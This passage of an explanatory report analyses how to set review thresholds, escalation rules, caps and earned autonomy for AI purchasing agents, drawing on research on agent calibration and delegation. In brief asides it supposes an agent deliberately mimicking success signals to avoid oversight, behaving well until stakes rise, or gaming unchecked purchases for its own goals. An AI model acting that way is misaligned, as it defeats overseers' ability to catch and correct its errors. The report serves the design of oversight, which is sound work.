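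Models with accurate average confidence sometimes made large errors on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's inferred belief about its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. A buying agent with the same pattern might ask its user needless questions about stationery and book flights without asking.

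### Confidence in stronger models

These eight models are small or mid-sized by 2026 standards, and the experiment used yes-or-no predictions instead of long tasks. Other results show that miscalibration persists in agents that carry out whole tasks, including some much stronger ones.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted that they would succeed at 77%. The researchers asked for estimates before, during and after the work. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agents had less information then, but the difference was not always significant. The best-calibrated estimates came from asking the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether it had succeeded. A principal could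 try this with purchases by telling the agent to look for reasons a booking might be wrong before it pays.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked four strong models to rebuild a computer program without seeing its source code and to score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests supplied the true scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and their self-assigned scores had little connection with their true scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several runs with true scores below 50.

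Claude Opus 5 did the opposite, usually underrating its work by more than 10 points. On one very hard program, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that their work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call these studies preliminary, and a model's score for its finished work is not the probability that a purchase is right. Still, an escalation threshold tuned for Opus 4.8 would probably make Opus 5 ask a human too often.

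Matsnev tested more directly whether confidence separates good runs from bad ones. He measured the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5.1's confidence, combined over all the steps of a shopping task, reached 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the prompt, but a score that only counted the steps reached 0.74 to 0.84. Much of the apparent signal in the combined confidence was therefore run length, since long runs tend to fail. On simulated versions of 11 real websites, the combined confidence did little better than guessing, at 0.46 to 0.66.

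The number of steps an agent takes is an easily measured warning sign. If the firm's agent normally buys a toner cartridge in eight steps and has now taken 40, the software running it can stop it and call the employee, even if the agent reports high confidence.

### Prompts and training that change when an agent asks

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what errors and questions cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of their models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as asking, so a model should ask when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

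| Model | Neither | Cost stated | Longer reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it was also allowed to reason longer. Longer reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it ask less often, so its choices were no better overall. The figures for longer reasoning come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

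They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, convert it to an error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and ask for help if the result was more than one. The training used three kinds of decision and cost ratios from 2 to 50. After training, the model chose correctly in every test but one, where asking and acting cost exactly the same. It did as well on film preferences, which were not in the training.

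This success depended on the accuracy figure in the hint. Without it, the trained model made the right choice about 84% of the time. The model had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic on that correctly. At high cost ratios the made-up figure did no harm, because any value in that range leads the model to ask. At a ratio of four, where the threshold lies at the edge of that range, the share of right choices fell to 48–68%.

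At the invented firm, an agent that asks when it is uncertain would ask about every $300 and $5,000 purchase, which the $200 approval threshold already requires. For $20 purchases, the dividing line is 80%, in the middle of its invented range. If the agent asked about half of these purchases, the firm would spend $900 on questions to avoid $90 of losses, and the safeguard's monthly result would turn from a $570 gain into a $240 loss.

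The principal would therefore do better to supply the accuracy figure than to ask the agent for one. The firm could use its own records, such as the share of past orders from each seller that an employee had to correct. That figure would be true, although the firm could not use it to tell which order from a reliable seller is wrong.

Anthropic constructs situations in which the request is ambiguous and rewards its model, Claude, for pausing instead of assuming. The company points out that no rigorous standard test compares how reliably different agents reveal their uncertainty. Buyers therefore have to compare results that each developer produces by its own methods.

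Asking an agent to monitor its own doubts may also distract it. Across Matsnev's five models and five sets of tasks, agents that reported one confidence figure succeeded at 28.6% of tasks, while those that reported two succeeded at 27.0%. He attributes the drop to agents spending reasoning on whether the request was vague, which he saw in runs he read. The difference is small enough that some or all of it could be due to chance.

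### A junior agent that hands over to a senior one

The escalation rule treats asking as a single decision at the end of the work. But an agent that gets into trouble halfway through a task could hand it over then and save the remaining effort, or continue for a while to see whether the trouble passes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models this choice for a cheap "junior" language model that can pass its work to a stronger "senior" one. The same mathematics applies if the senior is a human employee.

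The junior works in steps. After each step, a program estimates the chance that the junior's finished answer will be right, using signs such as how evenly the junior spreads its probability over possible next words. Let *q* be the chance that the senior gets the answer right, *γ* the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *κ* the cost of each further junior step. If the only alternative to handing over now is to finish the whole task alone, the junior should hand over when its chance of success is below

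***q* − *γ*/*L* + (steps left) × *κ*/*L*.**

At the last step, the final term disappears. If the senior is also perfect, the formula reduces to the rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. The term *q* accounts for an imperfect senior. Suppose the invented firm's agent can hand a purchase to an employee, who takes $6 of time to make it himself and gets 1% wrong. The agent should hand over a $300 purchase if it is less than 95% sure (99% − 6/150), a $20 purchase if it is less than 39% sure, and a $5,000 purchase if it is less than about 98.8% sure. An agent that is always 98% sure would hand over only the $5,000 purchases.

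The formula ignores the option of waiting. One more step may provide evidence that settles the matter, and the junior can still hand over afterwards. Shaikh computes the best policy by working backwards from the last step. At each step he compares the cost of handing over with the average cost of continuing and making the best choice at each later step.

He tested the policies in a simulation in which the junior is right 60% of the time and the senior 90%. Each task has 40 steps that cost 0.002 each, a handover costs 0.15, and a wrong answer costs 1. The last column adds the cost of wrong answers to the cost of the work.

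| Policy | Right answers | Tasks handed over | Cost of the work | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Senior alone | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Formula above, at every step | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Best policy | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The formula hands tasks to the senior too early. Its threshold at the first step is 83%, and the junior starts with a 60% chance of success, so 62% of tasks go to the senior almost immediately. Under the best policy, the junior continues unless its chance of success falls below a threshold that rises from 2% to 8% during the task. At the last step, this threshold jumps to 75% because no further evidence can arrive.

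The combination does better than the senior alone, which Shaikh attributes to the simulation's unrealistic assumption that the senior is right 90% of the time even on tasks the junior failed. He also ran a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model could hand tasks over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model failed 19% of all tasks but 44% of those the smaller one had failed. A human who sees only the hardest purchases will probably make more mistakes than their average suggests, which is a reason to set *q* below that average.

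In the same test, handing over to the larger model partway through an answer solved 75% of the tasks and generated about as much text as the smaller model did on its own. Letting the smaller model finish each answer before deciding whether to hand over generated 41% more text. The comparison counts text from both models equally, although larger models usually cost more to run. It also covers only one pair of weak models on one set of tasks, with a fixed threshold instead of the best policy.

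Shaikh's main theoretical result is an upper limit on the extra cost of poorly calibrated confidence. For a junior that hands over at the formula's threshold, this extra cost is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and the true chance of success. If the firm's agent is off by one percentage point on average, the extra cost is at most 10 cents on a $20 purchase, $1.50 on a $300 purchase and $25 on a $5,000 one. He concludes that developers should improve the estimates before they refine the decision rule.

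The errors that do the damage are those that look like successes. In the simulation, he disguised some of the failing tasks so that they gave off the same signs as tasks going well. With 30% of failures disguised, the share of right answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Handovers also fell, from 47% of tasks to 37%, so the junior asked for help less often as its judgement got worse. A booking for the wrong week is an error of this kind. (An agent that wanted to avoid oversight could produce the same signs deliberately.)

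Principals who rent a model usually can't copy this method directly, because it relies on probabilities inside the model that many providers don't reveal, or reveal only after the text is complete. They can still ask the agent for a confidence figure, with the weaknesses described above, or watch external signs such as the number of steps.

### Several agents that share one person

The escalation rule treats the burden of a question as fixed. But a person may have several agents working for him, and while he answers one, the others wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has a task that lacks one detail, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the detail or do work that doesn't need it. It can also send a question and keep working or searching while it waits. The person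 is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the detail is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the detail is less likely to be there, so the second search has a 21% chance and the third 14%. An agent with nothing else to do should therefore ask after a certain number of failed searches, which depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a delay. In one worked case, the agent should ask at once if an interruption is up to one and a half times as bad as a period's delay, but only after three failed searches if it is eight times as bad.

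An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. If it has nothing else to do, waiting for an answer wastes its time, so it may as well search first. If it still has hotels to compare, it can ask the couple about dates and compare hotels in the meantime. If it then finds the dates in the couple's calendar, it can withdraw the question. In another worked case, having one unit of other work makes it best to ask sooner, even though this raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses its principal's time.

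### Why no ranking made agent by agent is best

Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, having a person answer the one with the highest urgency score first is not always best, whatever the score, if it is computed from each task alone. Their counterexample has only three tasks, described here as purchases with costs in dollars.

Purchase A costs the firm $4 for every hour it waits, and its missing detail has a 75% chance of being in the firm's records. Purchase B costs $1 an hour, and its detail has a 10% chance of being there. Purchase C costs 50 cents an hour, and its detail is not in the records. An agent can search the records in an hour for one cent, and it finds the detail if it is there. The employee answers one question an hour, at a total cost of ten cents per question.

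Suppose only A and B are waiting. If the employee answers A first, both purchases wait for an hour ($5), and the question and B's search together cost 11 cents. B's search has a 90% chance of failing, and B would then need another hour and another question ($1.10). The average total is $6.10. If he answers B first, the first hour costs the same $5.11, and A's search has a 25% chance of failing, which would add $4.10. The average total is then about $6.14, so he should answer A first.

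Only the employee can resolve a third question, C. If he answers A first, B's search will probably fail, leaving both B and C waiting for him. If he answers B first, A's search will probably succeed, leaving only C.

| Purchases waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $6.10 | $6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | $7.65 | $7.36 | $7.86 |

A and B are the same as before, but the better choice between them has reversed. If each is scored only on its own details, the scores are the same in both situations, so their order must be wrong in one of them.

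Exact calculation avoids the problem but quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with every added task. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the exact cost of each task as if the agent had the employee to itself, then the exact cost of each pair of tasks that share him. The difference between a pair's cost and the sum of its two separate costs is the price of competing for his attention. Suppose waiting costs $4 an hour for one purchase and $1 an hour for another, neither agent has anything else to do, records can't help, and the employee is available half the time. He should answer the $4 purchase first, and the other then waits two extra hours on average, so the price is $2. The policy adds up these prices over all pairs and chooses the cheapest plan for the next period.

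### What coordination saves

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with three simple rules on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks. On average, the policy cost 18% less than never searching and always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible.

Most of that saving comes from the calculation made for each task, not from coordination. A simpler policy that makes the same calculation but ignores the competition for the person's attention came within 1.24% of the lowest cost, and coordination saved only 1.1% beyond it. For somebody with three or four agents, having each agent sensibly weigh searching against asking therefore matters much more than having a central program rank their questions. Coordination becomes more valuable with scale, saving 12%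 compared with the simpler policy in simulations with 48 tasks.

The researchers also tested agents based on the language model gpt-6.1-sol on procurement tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit it did not know. The agents got every quotation, calculation and final choice right. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, coordination saved an average of 11% compared with the simpler policy. Results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks behind that average, although the researchers' model predicts a saving of 9%. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, coordination saved nothing, and asking every time was just as good.

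The policy requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. On 144 of the four-task sets, it normally cost at most 1.8% more than necessary. Wrong estimates raised the worst case to about 10%, and the most harmful mistake was underestimating the person's availability.

Because the agents in this model never act on a guess, and both the records and the person are always right, the model measures the cost of asking but not the errors that asking prevents. The escalation rule includes the cost of errors but takes the cost of asking as given. The two can be combined by counting the delay a question causes elsewhere as part of its cost, as with a busy reviewer's check. Suppose a question takes $2 of an employee's time and holds up another agent's urgent order, which costs the firm $3. The question then costs $5, and the confidence needed to make a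 $300 purchase without asking falls from 98.7% to 96.7%. An agent whose 98% confidence is accurate should therefore ask about that purchase when the question delays nothing else, but go ahead without asking when it would hold up the urgent order.

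## Combining the safeguards and relaxing them with experience

Combining safeguards gains less than the sum of their separate gains when they catch some of the same mistakes, because each mistake can be prevented only once. At the invented firm, reviewing every purchase above $200 gains $570 a month if the employee catches every error. Suppose the agent can also flag purchases it is unsure about. It flags 10% of purchases at every price, and these contain 80% of its errors. Reviewing only the flagged purchases would gain the firm $560. The two gains add up to $1,130, which is more than the $950 that all the agent's errors cost.

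### Using price and doubt together

Of the 100 flagged purchases, 16 are bad, compared with 4 of the other 900. The table shows the average loss a review prevents in each group.

| Price | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.60 | $0.04 |
| $300 | $24 | $0.67 |
| $5,000 | $400 | $11 |

A review costs $2, so by the threshold formula the firm should review all ten $5,000 purchases and the nine flagged $300 ones. These 19 reviews cost $38 and avoid $716 of expected loss, a gain of $678. Compared with reviewing by price alone, the firm skips 81 reviews of $300 purchases, which saves $162 and adds $54 of expected loss.

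The next table adds the case of an employee who notices only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's coding testers did.

| What the employee does | Purchases he handles | Gain if he catches every error | Gain if he catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything above $200 | 100 | $570 | −$95 |
| Reviews everything flagged | 100 | $560 | −$97 |
| Reviews all $5,000 purchases and flagged $300 ones | 19 | $678 | $59 |
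| Makes those 19 purchases himself | 19 | $602 | $602 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer makes no errors of his own. A firm that doubts its reviewer can therefore keep most of the benefit by having him make the doubtful purchases from scratch, which takes him under two hours a month.

The assumed flag is good, with a score of about 0.86 on Matsnev's measure, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5.1's confidence came close to that in a simulated shop but fell far short on simulated versions of real websites. The combined rule beats reviewing by price alone only if the flagged purchases contain more than 40% of the errors, which corresponds to a score of about 0.65. Newer models may not help much, because a flag depends on discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), discrimination has improved little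 across model generations, although calibration has improved noticeably.

### What a cap or a refund still adds

After the 19 reviews, $234 of expected loss remains, $180 of it on the $20 purchases. A $1,000 cap per purchase does not reduce that $180, and it is redundant for the large purchases if the employee reviews them well.

A daily cap is still useful because the flag comes from the same agent that makes the mistakes. An agent that reorders the same $95 item all night may flag none of the orders, and each costs too little to trigger the price rule. A daily cap of $2,500 stops the agent anyway, and it should rarely interfere with the roughly $1,400 a day the agent normally spends without review.

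Refundable terms are most useful on purchases that look doubtful but are too small to justify a review. On a flagged $20 purchase, the right to return the goods is worth about 51 cents if the firm notices 80% of errors in time and each return takes $6 of work. At a premium of 0.5%, that right costs 10 cents. Buying refundable terms on all 90 such purchases would raise the monthly gain from $678 to about $715. On an unflagged $300 purchase, the right is also worth 51 cents but costs $1.50. An agent that can estimate its own uncertainty should therefore pay for refundable terms only when it is in doubt.

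Reviewing large purchases can also reveal problems with small ones. If every purchase in a month went wrong, the unreviewed purchases would cost the firm $22,500. But the employee reviews a $5,000 purchase about every three days. If he stops the agent at the first bad one, it will have spent at most about $4,500 on smaller goods, and the firm will lose about $2,250, less whatever it recovers by returning goods. This works only if the same fault affects both large and small purchases.

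### How many clean purchases justify a higher limit

All these figures rest on a guess that 2% of purchases go wrong. As the agent makes more purchases, the firm can replace that guess with the error rate it observes.

Doctors face the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* patients in a row without a complication is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 purchases without an error, then, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%.

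At 1%, the threshold for a perfect reviewer rises from $200 to $400, and the $300 purchases no longer need review. The table shows how long a clean record must be before review costs more than it saves at each price.

| Price | Review pays if the error rate exceeds | Clean purchases needed | Time at the firm's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | about 15 | half a day |
| $300 | 1.33% | 225 | two and a half months |
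| $5,000 | 0.08% | 3,750 | 31 years |

The firm could relax its limits on mid-sized purchases within three months, but it will never collect enough evidence to stop reviewing the large ones.

An agent that errs on 0.5% of purchases is accurate enough to buy $300 goods alone, but it has a 78% chance of failing a test that requires 300 purchases without a mistake. With one error in 300, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.6%, so the firm should keep reviewing a little longer instead of restarting the count. The test rarely passes an unreliable agent, since one that errs 2% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of completing 300 purchases without a mistake.

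A record with no detected errors is less reliable when the checks are poor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the methods of detection were before trusting a count of zero. If the employee notices 13.6% of errors, 300 purchases without a detected error show only that the rate of detected errors is below 1%. The true error rate could be as high as 7.4%, and the firm would need about 2,200 such purchases to support a claim that it is below 1%. A wrong size shows up only when the parcel arrives, so the firm should not count a purchase as error-free before then.

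### Why a record on small purchases says little about large ones

After one month, the invented firm has 1,000 error-free purchases and could use the 3/*n* rule to claim an error rate of at most 0.3%. That limit applies to large purchases only if the agent is equally reliable at every price. Only ten of the purchases cost $5,000, and ten error-free purchases are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. Drug safety specialists apply the 3/*n* rule separately to subgroups such as age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

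*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. Its expected squared error at a task is the product of the distances to the nearest such points on the left and right, divided by the length of the gap between those points. The error is zero at the ends of a gap, largest in the middle, and a sixth of the gap's length on average, but the user can't see where the gaps are.

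Gans compares the points to the pylons of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span he experiences is 6.8 metres. If he can tolerate only 6 metres, he would wrongly judge the bridge acceptable from its 5-metre average. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but he still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Similarly, better models err less everywhere but remain just as uneven.

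A purchasing record can mislead a firm because it may cover only a few kinds of purchase. Reordering paper from the same supplier 300 times tests an agent on only one simple task, so it gives little evidence of how the agent would handle other purchases.

The more alike a user believes two purchases to be, the more he can learn about one by checking the other. In Gans's model, the square of the correlation limits how much he can learn. If the user thinks the agent's reliability on paper orders and on server orders has a correlation of 0.3, checks on paper orders can remove at most 9% of his uncertainty (measured as variance) about server orders, however many he makes. With a correlation of 0.9, they could remove up to 81%.

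Gans also derives what he calls a speed limit on learning where a system is reliable. If the user always tests the task he is least sure about, his greatest remaining uncertainty after *t* tests is at most proportional to the noise in each test, times the most information that *t* tests could yield, divided by *t*. The name is a little misleading, because the theorem guarantees a minimum rate of learning, not a maximum. The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks become more varied. Under one of the rates he cites, for a fairly rough pattern of reliability, halving the bound takes four times as many tests if purchases differ in two respects and 32 times as many if they differ in eight. A firm that buys office supplies from five sellers can therefore learn its agent's weak spots much faster than a household that uses an agent for travel, gifts and repairs.

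Most principals also won't test an agent on the tasks where they are least sure of it, because a failed test costs money. They delegate only tasks they are already confident about, so they get feedback only on those. Gans shows that if a user can't infer an agent's reliability on one task from its reliability on sufficiently different tasks, a cautious user never discovers improvements on tasks far from those he delegates. For example, a new version of the agent might buy servers perfectly, but a firm that never lets it buy them would gain nothing. Gans's proof optimistically assumes that updates never make the agent worse at anything, but the problem remains without that assumption.

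A cap that hands every large purchase to an employee creates this problem. Requiring approval avoids it, because the agent still prepares the purchase and the firm records the employee's decision. The firm can keep the cap and still get a record of the agent's work if the agent drafts each large purchase while the employee makes his own, and he then compares the two. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls this *shadow mode*. At $2 a comparison, it would cost the firm $20 a month. Since the evidence carries over best between similar purchases, the firm would learn more by trying the agent on $600 orders after a good run at $300 than by jumping to $5,000.

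Drafts are limited evidence of how an agent will handle real transactions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of paper trading, in which an agent trades with imaginary money. Success there may show that the agent builds sensible strategies and respects its limits, but not how it copes with real prices, partly filled orders or irreversible losses. Similarly, drafted orders don't show how an agent responds when a seller changes the price at checkout.

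The number of steps in a task matters as well as its size. *From Determinism to Delegation* points out that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 dependent steps without error only 36% of the time, if errors are independent. The firm's 300 clean purchases support an error rate of at most 1% per purchase. For a business trip that takes 20 steps of similar difficulty, the same record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%.

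### Rules for raising and lowering limits

Several proposals turn such evidence into formal rules. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent separate permission for each skill. The agent first drafts work for a human to review, then produces outputs that the human endorses, and finally acts alone. Demotion is automatic, but a human must authorise each promotion after the initial stage. For these promotions, the share of outputs that the human corrects must also be low and must have fallen since three review periods earlier. If the firm has a reliable automatic measure of quality, the agent must pass that too.

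An agent that needed no corrections from the start would never meet the requirement that corrections must have fallen. A firm would do better to drop that requirement and rely on the low correction rate alone.

Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices. For the invented firm, this would also measure the catch rate. Weber and Taneja work at the company that built the system. Their small trial, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, measured the quality of the system's answers but did not test the promotion rules.

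Any record describes the agent that earned it, which may no longer be the agent in use. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list six kinds of change that can make an earlier permission out of date:

- a different model, or new standing instructions or memory
- a new tool, service or password
- a sub-agent that takes over part of the work
- a new phase of the task, such as moving from browsing to buying
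- outside text that the agent has saved and now follows
- a change to the approval rules or other controls

A change of phase can matter even though nothing in the agent has changed. Three hundred good product comparisons are not 300 good purchases.

Zhang and Zhang propose that the user, when granting permission, specify which changes to the agent leave the permission valid and set a ceiling on what the agent may do under it. A good record can raise the active limit toward the ceiling, but only the user can move the ceiling. The invented firm could start its agent at $200 and let the limit rise to $1,000 as the agent makes purchases without problems. They prove that no change in the agent can take it past the ceiling, provided that a monitor it cannot alter checks every action correctly. They have not measured how often changes invalidate a permission or how much the interruptions would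 cost. A ceiling matters most for an agent with goals of its own, which might behave well until the stakes rise, but it also limits the damage when a firm misreads an honest record.

*Soei* (2026) proposes withdrawing a coding agent's autonomy automatically when its measured performance worsens, for instance after a model upgrade. The firm could apply a simple version of this by reviewing the next 30 purchases after every upgrade, at a cost of $60. If the error rate has jumped to 10%, a reviewer who catches every error has a 96% chance of finding at least one. An agent still at 2% would also make at least one error in 45% of such batches, so after a first error the firm should check another batch rather than demote the agent immediately.

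These schemes are mostly untried. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets its agent read files and edit the user's working folders freely but requires approval for every job it submits. Its developers say they would need evidence that the agent works reliably without human correction before relaxing that requirement.

### How people relax their oversight in practice

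Users of coding agents have been relaxing their oversight without formal rules. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, through both Claude Code and the interface that other companies use to build agents.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stopping.

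Anthropic's explanation is that new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users getting round to changing it, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who found the agent useful enough to keep using it. The study doesn't report whether the agent had performed well enough to justify relaxing oversight, or whether users interrupted at the right moments.

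Users also let the agent run for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, as well as better models. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

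Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. On hard tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
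| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About one stop in nine is a request for approval, the only kind that resembles an approval threshold. In most of the others, the agent asks for something that only the user can supply. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

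The researchers examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), probably in part because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

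The 0.8% is a share of actions, not tasks, so it can understate how often a purchasing task includes an irreversible step. If an agent takes 125 steps to find and book a hotel, and only the payment for a non-refundable room is irreversible, then 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but every booking ends with an irreversible action. The figure also reflects little e-commerce, which made up no more than a few percent of the actions, while software engineering made up nearly half.

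Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require humans to approve every action, and that people's ability to monitor an agent and intervene matters more. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer approval prompts, but its testers' poor record of catching problems supports the same advice. Monitoring suits coding because a programmer can test the code before releasing it. A payment takes a second, so a shopper who relies on interrupting his agent will usually be too late, unless the seller holds the goods or the purchase is refundable.

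## Whether the safeguards hold against a self-interested agent

The calculations for the invented firm assume that the agent gets 2% of its purchases wrong under every rule. But an agent with its own goal may adjust its purchases to avoid checks, just as a buyer who takes kickbacks will take them on the orders that nobody checks.

Delegating to a self-interested agent can still be worthwhile. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more than they do. They prove that a principal willing to delegate every decision must expect the agent's preferences to match his own almost exactly. The condition is much weaker for a particular kind of decision, where an agent with clearly different values may be worth using if it is well enough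 informed.

### A cap and an agent that always wants a little more

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard model of this problem in 1977. The principal cannot use bonuses or fines, but decides which amounts the agent may spend. The agent knows the right amount but picks whichever permitted amount it likes best.

Suppose the right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the agent always wants to spend $100 more than the right amount. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so spending $200 too much is four times as bad as spending $100 too much. Let *b* be the extra amount the agent wants, in thousands of dollars, so *b* = 0.1 here.

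Without a cap, the agent overspends by *b* on every order, and the loss is *b*². A cap changes only the orders on which the agent would otherwise exceed it. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the condition for the best cap, which is that it equals the average right spend on those orders. With a cap of *c*, the agent hits the cap whenever the right spend lies between *c* − *b* and 1. The average of that range is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which equals *c* when

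***c* = 1 − *b*.**

The best cap is therefore $900. On 80% of orders (1 − 2*b*), the agent stays below it and overspends by the full $100. On the other 20%, it spends exactly $900, and the error runs evenly from $100 too much to $100 too little, which gives an average squared error of *b*²/3. The total loss is

**(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.**

At *b* = 0.1, the loss falls 13%, from 0.01 to 0.0087, and the average overspend falls only from $100 to $80. The table shows other values of *b*, where the typical error is the square root of the average loss.

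| Extra the agent wants | Best cap | Typical error without a cap | Typical error with it | Cut in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $950 | $50 | $48 | 7% |
| $100 | $900 | $100 | $93 | 13% |
| $250 | $750 | $250 | $204 | 33% |
| $500 | $500 | $500 | $289 | 67% |

In the last row, the agent spends $500 on every order, as the firm would if it had no agent and no information. The capped agent does better than this in every other row, so the firm gains more from the agent's knowledge than it loses to the agent's bias.

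A cap works far better against an honest agent's worst mistakes than against a bias toward spending slightly more, because caps stop extreme amounts and an agent with that bias rarely requests them. Suppose an unbiased agent adds an extra zero to 2% of these orders. A $1,000 cap, which never blocks a correct order, removes 99% of the resulting loss. If the unbiased agent is instead off by $100 in either direction at random, the $900 cap removes less than 7% of the loss.

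### Agents that ignore what the principal needs

Holmström's agent is fairly cooperative, because it wants to spend more when the principal needs more. An agent that earns a commission on the price wants to spend as much as possible. It would spend $900 on every order, with a typical error of $493, and the firm would do better to lower the cap to $500 and forgo the agent's knowledge. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes this point generally. If the agent's preferences don't depend on circumstances, its choice within a permitted range reveals none of its information, and the principal does better with the right to veto what the agent proposes. So requiring approval has an advantage over a cap when the agent earns a commission.

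A cap is not always the best limit, even for Holmström's agent. According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that no other set of permitted amounts beats a single range in the example above. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that a single range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. But the result also depends on how the right spend varies. In an example from Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, shifted here to the same scale, the right spend is equally likely to be $400 or $900, and the agent wants to spend $100 more. If the firm permits only those two amounts, the agent always chooses correctly, because when the right spend is $400 it wants $500, which is closer to $400 than to $900. Under the best cap, $900, it overspends on half the orders. A firm that buys in standard sizes may therefore do better with a list of allowed packages than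 with a cap.

### When the firm does not know what it should be spending

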